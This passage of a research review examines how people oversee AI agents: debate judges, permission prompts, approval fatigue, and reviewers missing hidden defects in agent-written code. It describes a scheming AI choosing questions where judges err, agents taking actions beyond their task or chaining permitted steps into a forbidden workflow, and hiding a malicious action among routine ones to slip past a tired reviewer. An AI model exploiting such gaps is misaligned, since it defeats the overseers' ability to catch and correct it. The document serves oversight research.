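Certifying a safeguard would also require known correct answers, which the most important safety questions lack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree on the answer, so nobody could calculate what share of errors the judge catches. Methods of scalable oversight often break a large question into smaller ones like this and assume that a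 person can judge each one correctly.

An AI that wanted to mislead its judges would also choose which questions to mislead them on. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a statement to defend, so, as they note, their results describe average rather than worst-case performance. A judge who is right 90% of the time on assigned questions could be right far less often on questions the AI picked because people tend to get them wrong.

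Recchia and colleagues describe someone whose job is to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being safe. The stakes would be far higher than in any of these experiments, but they might not make the judge more careful. The judge already knows the model is usually right, and may work for an organisation that hopes the answer is yes. If the organisation punishes a false alarm more than a missed warning, the judge has a reason to accept the model's word even when the evidence is doubtful. Most of the experiments did not test that pressure, because they either rewarded correct rejections and correct acceptances equally or paid the judge the same for any answer.

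## Approving the work of AI agents

The judges in the debate experiments had one answer to accept or reject, whereas a person overseeing an AI agent has to judge a series of actions that the agent takes by itself, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing what it did.

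Much of overseeing an agent is answering requests for permission. Before a risky step, the agent stops and the person clicks to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line, which may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

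Sometimes the problem with an agent's request lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

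Agents keep logs of their steps, but these are long and can be wrong. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One employee read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user and wants the job finished. A developer who refuses to approve a command delays their own work, whereas a radiologist can reject an AI's reading and still complete the case.

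### Code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review an agent's finished work. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault and failed the automatic tests, and in the last two it had a hidden defect but passed them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

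| Task | Hidden defect | Caught | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
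| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, a catch rate of 39%. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The rates for individual tasks are rough because each task had only about 12 participants. The true rate could be as high as 38% for the timetable defect and from 43% to 95% for refunds.

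Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The experiment may understate how carefully people check code that matters to them. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would deserve more checking. But participants also had an easier job, and more reason for suspicion, than a developer who receives a thousand lines from an agent that is usually right. The functions were short, the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, and participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three.

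### Checking without finding out

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as running tests, reopening the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight requires the person to find the defect and deal with it.

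The researchers traced how far participants got with each hidden defect.

| Furthest point reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
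| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. A manager who counted checks would therefore report that 92% of the work had a proper review, even though participants had fixed only 39% of the defects. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, while the share of cases with extra checking stayed at about 92%. By the later tasks, participants were choosing better checks and understanding the results.

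The refund defect shows why the choice of check matters. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not reveal the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find it, a reviewer had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero, however many other tests they ran.

Activity can even be misleading. Participants who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but they probably spent some of that time fixing the defect. Self-reports were of some use, since people who caught one defect and missed another tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

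### What a 97% approval rate means

The most easily available figure on permission requests is how often users approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate, like the override rates in courts, does not show whether reviewers refused the right requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests may have stopped every harmful one or hardly any, and a rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent improved or that reviewers stopped reading the requests.

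Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command to list some files does, so the difference in rejection rates is weak evidence of inattention.

Users' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Losing attention after repeated requests is called approval fatigue. The approval rate leaves out many of the most fatigued users, because people who tire of prompts can turn them off. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began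 with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by having a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

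The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than someone whose own database was at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The company also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

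Human review would have added little to that check. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### A reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make an agent more dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then gets worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is

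*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 120 actions, and 20 of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. A filter sends 40 actions to the reviewer, including 16 of the dangerous ones. The other four dangerous actions run unreviewed, and the reviewer misses about one of the 16, so about five get through. If the filter sends all 120 actions, none run unreviewed, but the reviewer gets tired and misses about ten of the dangerous ones.

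Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model scored how risky each action was.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
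| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model, not from observing people review requests. Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way.

The result also depends on which actions the filter selects. In this model, an extra request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one and uses up attention. If the filter in the example chose its 40 actions at random, it would ask about only seven of the dangerous ones, and about 14 would get through, which is worse than asking about everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation with assumed fatigue, similarly concludes that fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter. Its ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

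Anthropic's testers give some support to the idea that reviewers tire, but even when fresh they caught a smaller share of dangerous actions than the 20% that the reviewer in Turan's model catches when exhausted. If the testers are typical, most of the failure occurs before fatigue sets in, and sending fewer requests would fix only a small part of it. Some reviewers also tire less quickly. The English mammogram readers showed no decline in the share of cancers they found, even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a break.

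An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, hiding it among 50 routine actions got it approved 40% of the time when the filter requested approval for nearly every action.

### Remedies and how far people have tested them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention and skill it requires. They collect remedies from research on automation and design. Developers could make reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or group related actions into one review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people practise without AI, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. They could also assign reviews to people who do not benefit from approving the work.

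The paper does not test any of these on people who oversee agents. Two are new proposals from the researchers, who suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewer tires. The first would need care, because most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* looked for more evidence and still missed the defect.

Other researchers have tested better displays. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each in a session of about 20 minutes. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

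| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests denied | Legitimate requests denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. The further improvement from the log to the consequence summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. People also became more suspicious as the displays became more informative. Under the signal detection model used earlier, this alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 57%, so the rest of the rise to 76% reflects better judgement.

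The benefit might not last at work. If one request in 100 were unsafe, then in every 1,000 requests, someone with the best display would catch about eight of the ten unsafe ones and deny about 140 legitimate ones. After a few weeks, many people would probably become more willing to approve requests. Nobody in the study saw an incorrect summary, and Hossain and colleagues say researchers need to test whether reviewers would notice one.

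In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned log that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Another idea is to let users set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved each action separately blocked 60% of these excessive actions. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved two thirds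 of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Not all of those approvals were lapses, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Still, the rules cut prompts from 18 to 11 and did not make people more careful with those that remained. The capacity model could still be right, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

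*Options, Not Clicks* tested a remedy that demands less attention. It offered 16 participants narrower permissions, such as access to one folder instead of every file, which limit the damage a careless click can do. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary prompts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies that is consistent with this approach. In that comparison, the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

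Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors for reviewers to catch, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the effect of a reminder that the agent is fallible may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result justifies a larger study but is not yet a basis for deciding how often to plant errors.

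### One session and months of approvals

Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Yan's experiment took 11 minutes, and the one by Hossain and colleagues took 20.

A short session can still show that fatigue is not needed to explain a missed defect, if people miss it in their first hour, with fresh attention and a warning about the tests. It can also show which facts a newcomer needs on the screen. It cannot show how the same person will behave after the ten-thousandth prompt. By then, reviewers may have learned where an agent tends to fail, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* perhaps began to do by the second round. They may also have lost the programming skill that helped them find defects.

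Usage records cover longer periods than experiments do. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The records don't show why it rises: experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate, or they may have stopped reading the approval requests.

A longer experiment that relied on naturally occurring errors would take a lot of review time. Suppose one task in 100 contains a hidden defect and each task takes eight minutes to review. Estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 defects, which means reviewing 10,000 tasks over more than 1,300 hours. Planting harmless errors in people's ordinary work over several months would take far less review time and would test people on projects they care about.

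People may not review an agent's actions carefully even when they care about the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. The reports leave out mistakes that users stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how often users catch them. But they show that some people turn off approval prompts even when their own files are at risk.

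The job is also changing faster than researchers can study it. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A session returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and the agent may also ask the user directly about a blocked action. Users will therefore see fewer requests, but a larger share of them will be doubtful. That should reduce fatigue, but someone who has approved nothing for days may suddenly have to judge a difficult action in work they have not been following. None of these experiments tested that situation.
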